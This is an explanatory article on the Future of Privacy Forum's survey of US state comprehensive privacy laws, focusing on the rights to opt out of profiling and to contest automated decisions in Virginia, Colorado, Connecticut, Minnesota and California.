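# "Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law": the Future of Privacy Forum's survey and its account of profiling and automated decisions

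## The report, its authors and the state laws it surveys

The United States has no general federal law on what companies may do with personal data. Congress has legislated only for particular fields, such as banking, health care and schooling, and since 2018 states have been passing comprehensive privacy laws to cover the rest. These laws set basic rights and duties that apply across industries and types of personal data. They typically let people find out what data a company holds about them, correct or delete it, take a copy elsewhere, and refuse some uses of it. People can usually refuse profiling used in serious decisions, such as whether someone gets a loan, so the laws also apply to algorithmic systems.

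The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington, surveyed the state laws in November 2024 and again in December 2025. FPF says that it brings together industry, academics, civil society and policymakers, and that its US legislation team does not typically support or oppose particular bills. The survey likewise sorts and compares far more than it recommends, though it points out provisions that look weak.

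### Two editions and their author

Jordan Francis, a lawyer on FPF's policy staff, is the only named author of both editions. *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2024) is meant as an "on-ramp" for newcomers to the subject. It briefly describes the wording that most of the laws share and notes significant departures by individual states. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) follows the same plan, updates the survey through the end of the 2025 legislative sessions, and adds passages on location data and on the lack of new laws that year. FPF called this edition its "second annual report" on the subject. A third edition does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

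The survey's method is to give the common rule, the exception and why the exception matters. For example, the typical law limits data collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes the company has disclosed. Francis points out that this limit is procedural, since it depends largely on what the company chooses to disclose. Maryland departed from it in 2024 by tying collection to what a company needs to provide the product or service the person asked for. The survey does not fully state any one state's law, because Francis deliberately leaves out many exemptions and qualifications. For instance, the long list of business activities that the laws leave alone follows Connecticut's statute, with a warning that other states word theirs differently.

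Keir Lamont is not an author of either edition, but in 2024 Francis thanked him and Bailey Sanchez for their contributions. The 2025 edition mentions Lamont only in footnotes, as co-author of an article with Francis on definitions of sensitive data and of two papers on state AI law with Francis and Tatiana Rice. According to his staff profile, Future of Privacy Forum's *Keir Lamont*, he was senior director of the US legislation team. Before that he held positions at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology firms, and at a data governance programme at Ohio State University. Rice now leads the team.

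### What counts as comprehensive

Francis counts a law as comprehensive if it applies broadly, is not confined to one sector, and sets baseline rules for how organisations outside government collect, use and share consumers' data. This excludes some important statutes, such as Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which covers only health data, and California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which covers only services that children use.

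Florida's Digital Bill of Rights, enacted in 2023, is hard to classify. It reads much like the other laws, but most of it binds only companies that have more than $1 billion in global annual revenue and meet one of three further tests: earning at least half their revenue from selling online advertisements, operating a smart speaker with a voice assistant, or running an app store with at least 250,000 applications. Very few companies qualify. Francis therefore leaves Florida out of the count, but admits that the classification is "inherently subjective" and that a few of the law's rules, such as the need for consent before selling sensitive data, apply more widely. In October 2025, an action by Florida's attorney general against a connected-television platform made some privacy lawyers reconsider the classification, and Francis says later editions may reclassify the state if enforcement turns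 out broader than the text suggests.

### Controllers, data and exemptions

Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud host or a payroll firm might. It must follow the controller's instructions, help it answer requests from individuals, and sign a contract containing the terms the statute lists. Processors have fewer duties because they seldom deal with the public and do not decide why the data is processed. The states took this division and much other vocabulary from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but Francis calls many of the resemblances superficial. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes any personal data, a requirement these state laws lack.

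Personal data means any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person. The definition excludes publicly available information, largely because of free-speech concerns. It also excludes data that a company has stripped of its links to individuals, if the company promises not to restore them and binds anyone who receives the data to the same promise. Sensitive data is a narrower class that gets more protection. It usually includes racial origin, religion, health conditions, sexual orientation, immigration status, genetic and biometric identifiers, data from a known child, and location to within 1,750 feet.

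A company normally comes under the law only if it does business in the state or aims products at residents, and also handles the data of enough of them. The usual threshold is 100,000 residents, or 25,000 for a company that draws a set share of its revenue (20 per cent, say) from selling personal data. For several years most states copied these numbers exactly, regardless of population. Francis usefully compares the thresholds with census estimates. Virginia's 100,000 is 1.13 per cent of its people. Delaware's 35,000 looks much stricter but is 3.33 per cent, and Montana's original 50,000 was 4.40 per cent, the highest of all. Maryland's 35,000 is low even as a share of population, at 0.56 per cent.

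Several states have since lowered their thresholds. In 2025, Montana halved its threshold to 25,000 and Connecticut reduced its own to 35,000. Connecticut also extended its law, with some exceptions, to any company that handles sensitive data or offers personal data for sale. Delaware's threshold drops to 10,000 on January 1, 2027, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Ten thousand people is a little under one per cent of the state's population.

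Texas's 2023 law covers anyone who does business there and processes personal data, regardless of how many residents' data they process. It exempts small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, but even those need consent before they sell sensitive data. The sponsor's office said people had found numerical cut-offs arbitrary. Nebraska followed Texas, and Minnesota uses both a numerical cut-off and a small-business exemption.

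Government bodies are almost always exempt from these laws, and non-profits and universities often are. Where federal privacy law already applies, a state can exempt either the whole organisation (an entity-level exemption) or only the data that the federal law governs (a data-level exemption). An entity-level exemption can be much broader. Oregon's justice department worried that car dealers with a financing arm were claiming exemption for their entire business under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. After the 2025 sessions, fourteen of the nineteen states still exempted financial institutions as entities; Connecticut and Montana had just stopped. States moved to data-level exemptions faster in health care. Eight of the first ten states to legislate exempted whole organisations under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, whereas six of the last nine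 exempted only the data. Francis thinks the likely cause was alarm over reproductive health records after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

That trend may have stalled. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide to the four statutes passed that year, finds that all four exempt both the organisations and the data covered by the financial law and the health law.

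### California's law and the Washington framework

The state laws follow two models. California has its own, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA). Every other state on FPF's 2025 list used what can be called the Washington framework, after the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State legislators first introduced in 2019 and reintroduced in several later years. They never passed it, mainly because they could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue. Francis estimates that the CCPA covers about 39 million Americans and that versions of the Washington framework cover 108 million.

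| | CCPA | Washington framework |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Attorney general and a dedicated privacy agency | Attorney general alone |
| Sensitive data | People can tell a business to limit its use | The business usually needs consent first |
| People covered | Consumers, employees and business contacts | Consumers only |
| Regulations | Broad power to make them, including on major rights | Broad explicit power only in Colorado and New Jersey |
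| Lawsuits by individuals | Only over data breaches | None |

The framework and the CCPA are each stricter in some respects. The framework requires more of companies before they handle sensitive data. The CCPA covers employees, which other states' laws generally do not, and it applies to a business with more than $25 million in annual revenue, however few Californians that business deals with. It also leaves so much to regulation that its reach keeps growing, most recently through rules on automated decision-making technology.

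California legislated first but did not become the national template, which Francis attributes chiefly to the instability of its law. The CCPA began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew when the legislature quickly passed a similar bill. That version had no right to correct errors and no special protection for sensitive data. Voters added both in 2020 through a second initiative, which also created the privacy agency, and many regulations have followed. Lawmakers elsewhere would therefore have had no stable text to copy. The Washington bill, by contrast, had been through several rounds of redrafting and was simpler.

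Francis mentions the other explanation, lobbying, only in a footnote, as a "possible contributing factor". The footnote cites two *Politico* articles on coordinated industry efforts to promote the Washington framework, one by Brendan Bordelon and Alfred Ng in 2023 and one by Ng in 2024. Lobbying could account for much of the pattern, so it perhaps deserves more than a footnote. The two explanations are compatible, since a template that changes every year is also easy to lobby against, and Francis offers nothing that would separate their effects. The other states did pay attention to California. Francis cites a study by the law scholars Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and William McGeveran, who found that state legislators were reacting to the CCPA more than to the GDPR.

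The argument about lobbying continues. Vermont's governor vetoed a strong privacy bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in June 2026. According to MLex's *Consumer Reports says Vermont's privacy bill passage a win for Big Tech*, the consumer group Consumer Reports called the outcome a lesson in "the brute power of the Big Tech lobby". Consumer Reports had fought the milder bill and lost, so its statement is better evidence of how advocates see the process than of why legislators voted as they did.

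### The Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut models

Lawyers and lobbyists often speak of a "Virginia model", a "Colorado model" or a "Connecticut model". All three are versions of the Washington framework. Virginia was the first state to enact it, in 2021. Colorado adopted the framework later that year and Connecticut did so in 2022, and both strengthened it, partly with ideas from California.

One change broadened the definition of "sale". Virginia counts an exchange of data as a sale only if the company receives money, while Colorado also counts exchanges for "other valuable consideration". In Colorado, a retailer that trades its customer list for a marketing service has therefore made a sale, and its customers have a right to opt out of it. Colorado and Connecticut also came to require companies to honour opt-out signals, which are browser or device settings that automatically send a person's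 choice to each website. Without them, people have to opt out site by site, which few will do. Twelve of the nineteen states had such a requirement by the end of 2025. Both states have also added protections for teenagers, whereas the typical law had special protections only for children under 13. Connecticut went furthest when its legislators voted in 2025 to ban targeted advertising to anyone under 18.

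The labels are useful but imprecise. Morgan Lewis describes all four laws of 2026, including Vermont's, as largely "Virginia-style". McDermott's *More than just maple syrup* (2026) instead groups Vermont's bill with Connecticut's law, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* more specifically likens it to Connecticut's law as amended in 2025. Morgan Lewis seems to use "Virginia-style" to mean little more than "not California". Even that description fits Louisiana's law poorly, since the law borrows California's test of $25 million in revenue.

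### From nineteen laws to twenty-three

| Year | New comprehensive privacy laws | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 |
| 2021 | Virginia, Colorado | 3 |
| 2022 | Utah, Connecticut | 5 |
| 2023 | Iowa, Indiana, Montana, Tennessee, Texas, Oregon, Delaware | 12 |
| 2024 | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Kentucky, Nebraska, Maryland, Minnesota, Rhode Island | 19 |
| 2025 | None | 19 |
| 2026 | Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana, Vermont | 23 |

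No state enacted a new comprehensive privacy law in 2025, which puzzled people at the time. Francis and Stauss (2025), in *Retrospective*, mention hundreds of consumer privacy bills, and nine states amended their existing laws (California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kentucky, Montana, Oregon, Texas, Utah and Virginia). Francis doubted that legislators had lost interest, and suggested that the states most inclined to act might already have done so and that the rest would follow slowly, though the numbers were too small to support a firm conclusion.

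The gap now looks more like a pause. Francis had listed six states that came close to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2025, and three of them, Alabama, Oklahoma and Vermont, passed one in 2026. Louisiana, which was not on the list, also passed one that year.

None of the four new laws is in force yet. Oklahoma's and Louisiana's take effect on January 1, 2027, Alabama's on May 1, 2027, and Vermont's on January 1, 2028. They differ a good deal in scope. Alabama's has a low threshold of 25,000 residents but, as Morgan Lewis notes, exempts businesses that have fewer than 500 employees and do not sell data. Vermont's covers any company that handles the sensitive data of 3,000 residents, and requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. FPF ranks Vermont's law among the broadest in the country. The advocacy group EPIC had urged legislators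 to reject it, and EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) groups it with the many state laws that EPIC considers inadequate. These judgements can both be right, because FPF is comparing the law with those of other states and EPIC with the law it wants.

Published counts of the laws vary, mostly because of when they were made and whether they include Florida. FPF and EPIC both count Vermont as the 23rd state, and Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, gives the same total in November. Including Florida brings the total to 24. Mack, in *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement*, wrote of twenty states early in 2026, which matches a count of nineteen plus Florida. A June report from the think tank ITIF (2026) compared 21 laws, probably because its list closed before the last of that spring's statutes.

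Assessments of how much the state laws differ depend on what the assessor emphasizes, and sometimes on the assessor's interests. CCIA, whose members have to comply with the laws, complains of a growing patchwork and wants a single national law. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, the privacy law scholar Daniel Solove (2026) sees "more commonalities than divergences" and presents the laws as variations on a few shared structures. FPF's survey supports Solove on the laws' basic structure and CCIA on the details, which are multiplying. More than half of the 23 states have now amended their statutes, Delaware most recently, in September 2026. Congress is unlikely to resolve these differences soon. Experts who spoke to Quinlan (2026) for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* saw little prospect of a federal act before the end of the year.

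Massachusetts could be next. Its Senate passed a bill 40–0 in September 2025 that, like Maryland's law, limits what data companies may collect. The House passed its own version 146–0 in June 2026. According to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026), the House version would ban the sale of precise location data and, in some cases, let individuals enforce the law. No state that follows the Washington framework allows individual enforcement, and disagreement over it sank the original bill in Washington State.

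The two chambers still have to agree on one text. They have time because new rules allow formal sessions after the old July 31 deadline, as Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. But *Beacon Hill Roll Call* (Katzen, 2026) recorded no roll-call votes in either chamber in the week of November 16, and the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) recorded none the week after. In *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, still online in early December, the ACLU of Massachusetts urges legislators to keep the right to sue in the final text and accuses technology companies of "lobbying furiously" to weaken the bill.

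## The right to opt out of profiling

Most of the state laws let people opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used in certain serious decisions. In the typical law, the profiling opt-out is the provision that applies most directly to algorithms that score or rank people. Utah's 2022 law and Iowa's 2023 law, as enacted, did not include it. In states that grant the right, its scope depends on a few definitions and on exemptions elsewhere in the statute.

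### Profiling and consequential decisions

The definition of profiling is broad. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations*, which repeat the statute here, define it as "any form of automated processing" of personal data to evaluate, analyse or predict things about an identifiable person, such as their economic situation, health, interests, reliability or movements. Connecticut's wording is nearly the same. Profiling therefore includes both a lender's credit score and a streaming service's guess at what someone wants to watch. The states adapted the definition from the GDPR but dropped performance at work from its list, which fits their general exclusion of employees.

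The right itself is much narrower. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal data rights; consumers*, the opt-out covers profiling "in furtherance of" decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". Because of the words "in furtherance of", a score that someone merely consults when making the decision can be enough. But the decision must be on Virginia's closed list of consequential decisions. In the copy of the act posted by NCOIL (2023), an association of state insurance legislators, the list covers financial and lending services, housing, insurance, education enrolment, criminal justice, employment opportunities, health care, and basic necessities such as food and water. The right does not extend to film recommendations or a ranked social media feed.

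Francis traces the phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" to Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR does not define the phrase, so regulators and courts must decide which effects qualify, whereas the state laws list what counts. Article 22 also restricts the decision itself, with exceptions such as explicit consent, while the state laws restrict only the profiling, and only once a person opts out.

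The lists differ a little. Colorado's includes "essential goods or services", as did Connecticut's until a 2025 act removed that item while otherwise strengthening the right. Virginia counts a decision only if the controller both makes it and provides or denies the service. A firm that sells scores to landlords does not itself refuse anyone a flat, so an applicant may have to opt out with the landlord instead. Connecticut now also counts decisions made "on behalf of the controller". Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, an FPF analysis, thinks this probably covers intermediate decisions as well as final ones. All three definitions depend on the "provision or denial" of something, so it is unclear whether they cover a decision that only changes the terms, such as a higher deposit or interest rate.

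### Making the request

Under the Code of Virginia, a person sends the controller a request naming the right they want to use. The controller can check who is asking and has 45 days to respond, plus another 45 when reasonably necessary. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and explain how to appeal. It must decide any appeal within 60 days and, if it still refuses, tell the person how to complain to the attorney general. It cannot make people open a new account to send a request. In Connecticut, by contrast, controllers do not have to authenticate an opt-out, though they can refuse one if they have reasonable, documented grounds to believe it is fraudulent.

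These time limits suit advertising better than housing. A landlord may choose a tenant within days, which would make an answer after six weeks useless. Colorado handles this better because its rules require the controller to offer the profiling opt-out at or before the time of profiling. Once someone opts out, the controller must stop "as soon as feasibly possible", tell its processors to stop, and keep a record of the request.

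People also need to know that they are being profiled before they can opt out. In Colorado, the controller's privacy notice must state which decisions involve profiling and which categories of data the profiling uses. It must also explain the logic in plain language, describe any human involvement, and disclose whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and the results. Companies can withhold trade secrets. Connecticut relies more on individuals to ask for information. Since July 2026, they have been able to ask a company whether it is profiling them for a consequential decision.

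After an opt-out, the controller must stop using the person's data for that profiling, but it can keep the data and use it for other purposes. The opt-out clauses do not entitle anyone to a decision by a human. Still, the controller will often have to find another way to decide, because the laws typically forbid it to deny service to people for using their rights. That ban has an exception for products that need data the controller does not hold. The exception poorly fits a controller that says it cannot assess an application without a score, since it usually still has the data.

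Another exception could weaken the right more. Francis writes that the laws typically exempt steps a company takes at someone's request before entering into a contract with them. A landlord or lender could argue that scoring an application is such a step. If a court agreed, the right would rarely apply, because the decisions it covers are usually about things people apply for. The best counterargument is that processing under an exception must still be limited to what is necessary, and a company that can assess applicants by hand would struggle to show that it needs the score. Article 22 has a similar exception for contracts, but it also lets the person ask for a human to intervene, a safeguard the state exception lacks.

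### Human reviewers and "solely automated" decisions

Connecticut's original opt-out was narrower than Virginia's because it covered only profiling in furtherance of "solely automated decisions". The word "solely" has a precedent in Article 22 of the GDPR. It makes the opt-out easy to avoid, because a company that has an employee approve the computer's results can say that its decisions are no longer solely automated.

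Francis says it is debatable how limited a human's role must be for a decision to count as solely automated, and notes that this ambiguity may affect companies' incentives to put a human in the loop. An incentive to add a reviewer is not necessarily bad, because one who reads the file and catches mistakes may help an applicant more than an opt-out would. But if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, the applicant loses the right to opt out and gains nothing from the review.

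Colorado's statute, like Virginia's, does not contain the word "solely". When Colorado was preparing its regulations, Future of Privacy Forum (2022) urged it to make "a broad range of 'profiling' decisions" subject to the opt-out. The rules, which took effect in July 2023, distinguish three levels of human involvement:

- **Solely automated processing** has no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention. The controller must honour an opt-out.
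- **Human reviewed automated processing** has a human reviewer whose engagement falls short of the next standard, for instance someone who looks at the output without meaningfully considering it. The controller must honour an opt-out here too.
- **Human involved automated processing** has a human who gives "meaningful consideration" to the data or the output and has authority to change or influence the outcome. The controller may refuse the opt-out.

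A controller that refuses on this ground must still give the person an explanation. It must identify the decision and the categories of data, describe the logic and how the profiling is used, explain what the human does, state the benefits and possible consequences, and tell the person how to correct or delete the data.

This is a better test than "solely" because it depends on what the reviewer does, not just on whether there is one. It is still vague, since the definition sets no minimum time per file or expected share of overturned results, and applicants can't easily check a company's account of what its reviewers do. The rules also let companies refuse opt-out requests on a ground that is not in the statute. On paper, Virginia's right is therefore broader than Colorado's, though Virginia has no comparable regulations explaining how it works.

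Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) replaced "solely automated decisions" with "any automated decision". The change took effect on July 1, 2026, as Foley & Lardner's *Connecticut Dramatically Expands Its Data Privacy Act* (2026) confirms. Kim reads it as extending the opt-out beyond solely automated decisions, which must be right, since deleting "solely" would otherwise have no purpose. However, the act keeps the word "automated" without defining it, so a company could argue that a decision an employee made after reading a score was a human decision. Virginia's clause prevents that argument because it refers only to "decisions".

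### A rental application in three states

Suppose a company large enough to be covered by each state's law rents out flats through its own platform. It scores applicants with a model it built, using data it collected itself. If it bought a tenant-screening report instead, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would normally govern the report, and the state laws typically exempt what that act regulates. An applicant sends an opt-out before the company has scored her. The table shows whether the company has to honour it.

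| | Software decides alone | Employee approves the result at a glance | Employee weighs the file and can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes | May refuse, with an explanation |
| Connecticut, before July 2026 | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Connecticut, since July 2026 | Yes | Probably | Open to argument |
| Utah and Iowa, as enacted | No profiling opt-out | No profiling opt-out | No profiling opt-out |

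The states differ most on whether a platform can refuse an opt-out request because an employee glanced at the result before approving it. In Virginia, the employee's review makes no difference. In Connecticut, it might have been enough to defeat the request in June 2026, but probably would not have been in July. In Colorado, the platform would have to show that the employee meaningfully considered the application and had the authority to change the result.

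Now suppose the applicant wants a loan and the company is a bank. Virginia and Colorado have entity-level exemptions for institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so she cannot opt out in either state, even if software makes the whole decision. Connecticut switched to a data-level exemption in July 2026. Kim links the change to concern that payday lenders and car dealerships were exempt from the state's law. But Connecticut also added an exemption for banks and credit unions that engage only in financial activities, are supervised by a banking regulator, and have a programme for complying with that regulator's data requirements. An ordinary bank therefore remains exempt. The state's law now covers payday lenders, but much of their data on borrowers may still be exempt because the federal law probably governs it.

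Similar exemptions weaken the right for much of the rest of Connecticut's list. The state's law does not apply to insurers, health care providers covered by HIPAA, colleges, or non-profits. It also exempts state and local government bodies, which make most decisions in criminal justice. The exemptions probably weaken the right least in housing.

### Employment and pseudonymous data

Employment decisions are on all three lists, but employees and job applicants mostly cannot use the right. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*, a law firm's copy of the statute, defines a consumer as someone acting "only in an individual or household context", which excludes anyone acting in an employment context. Connecticut defines the term similarly and also exempts data about a person applying for or doing a job, if the company uses the data in that context. Colorado's law exempts certain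 employment records, and the rules defining those records treat job applicants as employees.

The words "employment opportunities" have very little left to cover. They might cover a career quiz that profiles people to suggest openings before they have applied anywhere. By contrast, the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 is meant to address. California is the exception among the states because its law covers employees. The state's regulations on automated decision-making technology let people opt out in advance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

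Connecticut's legislators tried to close part of this gap in 2026. A Connecticut General Assembly (2026) summary of that year's privacy bill lists eliminating an exemption for "certain processing decisions concerning employment" among the bill's purposes. Proskauer (2026), another law firm, says the act includes rules on employment-related processing and profiling, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* (2026), a detailed summary of the same legislation, mentions no such change.

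Holland & Knight (2026) explain that a separate Connecticut law on AI, passed that May, requires employers to give notice when automated processes are a substantial factor in an employment decision. Oddly, the notice must include information about the right to opt out of profiling under the privacy law, although that right does not apply in employment. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), the AI law also makes it employment discrimination to use AI to discriminate against employees.

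Pseudonymous data is personal data that a company cannot attribute to a particular person without extra information, which it keeps separately and protects. An example is a file of records under code numbers, with the names stored elsewhere. Most states exempt such data from requests for access, correction, deletion and copies, but not from opt-outs. Tennessee and Rhode Island also exempt it from opt-outs, including the one for profiling.

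Francis is mainly concerned about advertising, which relies largely on pseudonymous identifiers, and about buyers who could work out whom the data describes. The effect on consequential decisions is harder to judge. A landlord has to know whose application it is refusing, so the score must eventually be linked to a name. But a company could run its model on coded records, attach the names only at the end, and argue that the profiling itself used exempt data. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, but companies could not make it in most other states.

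### The burden on individuals

A more basic objection is that opt-outs place an unrealistic burden on individuals, who must manage their own privacy company by company. Francis cites the law professor Woodrow Hartzog's 2019 testimony to the US Senate for this view. The usual reply is that software can opt out for them, by sending the opt-out signals that many states require companies to honour.

In Colorado and Connecticut, at least, companies must honour opt-out signals only for targeted advertising and the sale of data, not for profiling. Colorado's rules expressly allow companies to ignore a signal sent for any other purpose. Yet the same rules let a signal's provider tell users that it covers "any and all opt-out rights available to you under state laws". A user who relied on this description could easily believe they had opted out of profiling when they had not.

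Both states do let an authorised agent make opt-out requests for someone, including requests about profiling, so a service could send them in bulk. The burden may also be lighter than for advertising, because people apply for a flat or a loan far less often than they visit a website. If the company offers the opt-out when they apply, as Colorado requires, using it takes little effort. Deciding whether to use it is harder, because an applicant can seldom tell whether she would do better with the model or with whoever would decide in its place.

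Some states require companies to get consent before profiling young people, instead of leaving them to opt out. Connecticut now requires opt-in consent before a company profiles a minor for certain automated decisions with significant effects. Kim suggests that older teenagers could have lost opportunities in work, finance and education under a complete ban. Virginia's rule covers only children under 13, and the Virginia Attorney General's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act Summary* (2026) explains that a parent or guardian must give consent in a form the company can verify.

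## Rights to contest automated decisions, and the laws that followed

People have to opt out before a decision is made, but most take an interest in a score only after it has harmed them. Minnesota's 2024 privacy law gave them a right to contest the decision afterward. Connecticut adopted a narrower version in 2025, and Francis lists the right among recent trends in state privacy law.

Minnesota's right to contest automated decisions was new among the states, though Article 22 of the GDPR already let people in Europe contest solely automated ones. The bill's sponsor called the right "unique" in *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025), a statement from the state attorney general's office, and said it would apply to decisions about jobs, housing and education. Jobs are a doubtful example, because the law does not cover people acting as employees.

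### Minnesota's right

Minnesota's right, set out in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, took effect on July 31, 2025. It arises when a controller has profiled someone in furtherance of a consequential decision. The person can then:

1. question the result of the profiling;
2. learn the reason that the profiling led to the decision;
3. learn, if feasible, what they might have done to get a different decision and what they might do to get one in future;
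4. review the personal data that the controller used in the profiling; and
5. if the decision turns out to rest on inaccurate data, have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

This right is broader than Minnesota's opt-out in one respect. The opt-out covers profiling in furtherance of "automated decisions", while the clause on contesting decisions omits the word "automated". If a landlord's employee reads a score and then refuses an applicant, the decision is arguably not automated, but the applicant can still contest it.

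The most unusual part is the requirement to tell people what would have changed the result. To do this, a company has to know how changing the inputs affects its model's output. That is easy for a simple points system and harder for a complex model, though a company can often find out by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. The words "if feasible" leave room for argument about how much of this work a company must do. A company can also withhold trade secrets.

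The statute requires a company to reconsider a decision only if the data contained an error. If a model gives people lower scores for moving house often, an applicant who really has moved often can question the result and learn the reason, but the company does not have to reconsider. Even when the data is wrong, the statute does not require a human to take part in the re-evaluation, so the company could correct the file and run the same software again.

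The procedure is slow, and a contested request could take 195 days, not counting the time the person needs to write an appeal. A controller has the usual 45 days to respond, plus a possible 45 more. If it refuses, the person can appeal to the same company, which has another 45 days and a possible extension of 60. To make the initial request easier, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office has published a model letter that asks for the reasons, the advice, a copy of the data and a review of the outcome.

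Controllers can refuse ordinary requests for access or correction when they cannot authenticate the person asking, but the statute leaves the right to contest out of that rule, probably by oversight. The omission matters because a tenant's file would be useful to an impostor, although the statute separately forbids controllers to disclose the most dangerous items, such as Social Security and bank account numbers.

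### Connecticut's narrower version

Connecticut's right has applied since July 1, 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year*, a law firm's summary that closely follows the statute, people can question the result of profiling, learn the reason for the decision and review the data. They can have errors corrected only if the decision concerned housing. After a correction, the controller must run the analysis again, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert*.

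Connecticut's law differs from Minnesota's in more than the limit to housing. It does not require advice on what would have changed the result. It applies "if feasible" to the whole list, while Minnesota's applies those words only to the advice. Its right covers "any automated decision", which again lets a company argue that an employee made the decision.

Outside housing, people in Connecticut can still use the general right to correct their data, but the company does not have to reconsider its decision. A borrower could get a wrong income figure fixed and still be refused the loan. This limit may matter less in practice than it seems to, because exemptions already weaken the law more in other fields than in housing.

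### The refused rental applicant

Suppose the applicant for a flat did not opt out. The platform's model counted the eviction of someone else with the same name and gave her a low score, and the software refused her.

In Minnesota, she can ask why and learn that an eviction record lowered her score. She can also ask what might have produced a different result, and the company might reply that a guarantor would have been enough. She can review the data, and if she shows that the eviction is not hers, the company must correct the record and re-evaluate the decision. In Connecticut, she can take the same steps if they are feasible, but the company does not have to tell her that a guarantor would have been enough.

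Neither right obliges the company to keep the flat empty while this happens. By the time it answers, it will probably have let the flat to someone else, and a favourable re-evaluation may help only with her next application to the same company. If other landlords hold the same false record, she has to contest it with each of them. The right is more useful when the company can still change the result, as with a waiting list or a renewal.

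If the eviction was hers but ten years old, her complaint would be that the model gave too much weight to a true fact, and neither state entitles her to a new decision on that ground.

### California's test of human involvement

California addressed automated decisions through regulation, with the California Privacy Protection Agency writing detailed rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The California Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), effective January 1, 2026. Businesses' ADMT duties begin a year later, on January 1, 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

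The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, the reviewer must:

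- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employee who approves every recommendation without opening the file fails this test, as does one who reads the file carefully but cannot overrule the software. The conditions resemble Colorado's older profiling rules, but a company gains more by meeting them. Its technology no longer counts as ADMT, so the company does not have to provide notice, access or an opt-out, or even the explanation that Colorado requires.

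An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) was much broader. It defined ADMT to include technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", which could have covered a score that a manager relied on when making a decision. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, complained that the draft rules turned a limited privacy law into "broad AI regulation" and wanted the opt-out confined to significant decisions made without human involvement. The final test closely matches that request. The agency also dropped ADMT duties for profiling people only to target advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

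The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed references to artificial intelligence. One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency disagreed because its definition covers any technology that does what the definition describes. The agency seems right, since the definition depends on what the software replaces and not on how it works.

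### Notice, access and the choice between opt-out and appeal

The duties apply when a business uses ADMT for a "significant decision", California's version of a consequential decision. These decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, health care, and work. California's list leaves out insurance, which Virginia's includes, but goes further on employment. It covers pay, task assignments, promotion, and dismissal, and California's law protects the employees affected.

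Before collecting data for such a decision, the business must give a notice that names the specific decision. "To make a significant decision" is too vague. The notice must explain which categories of data affect the output, how the business uses the output, and how it would decide about someone who opts out. If a person later requests access, the business must explain the logic clearly enough for them to understand how the system produced its output about them, and describe the part that the output played in the decision. As in Minnesota, it can withhold trade secrets. It does not have to suggest what would have changed the result.

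By default, the business must offer an easy way to opt out. It cannot demand an account or a verified identity, and a cookie banner is not enough. If someone opts out before processing starts, the business must not start it. If the request comes later, the business must stop within 15 business days and tell its service providers to stop.

But a business can choose to offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. The reviewer must know how to use the software's output, consider whatever the person submits, and have authority to overturn the decision. A landlord, for example, could let software decide every application and involve an employee only when someone objects. That is likely to be cheaper than running a second process for people who opt out, so many businesses will probably prefer it.

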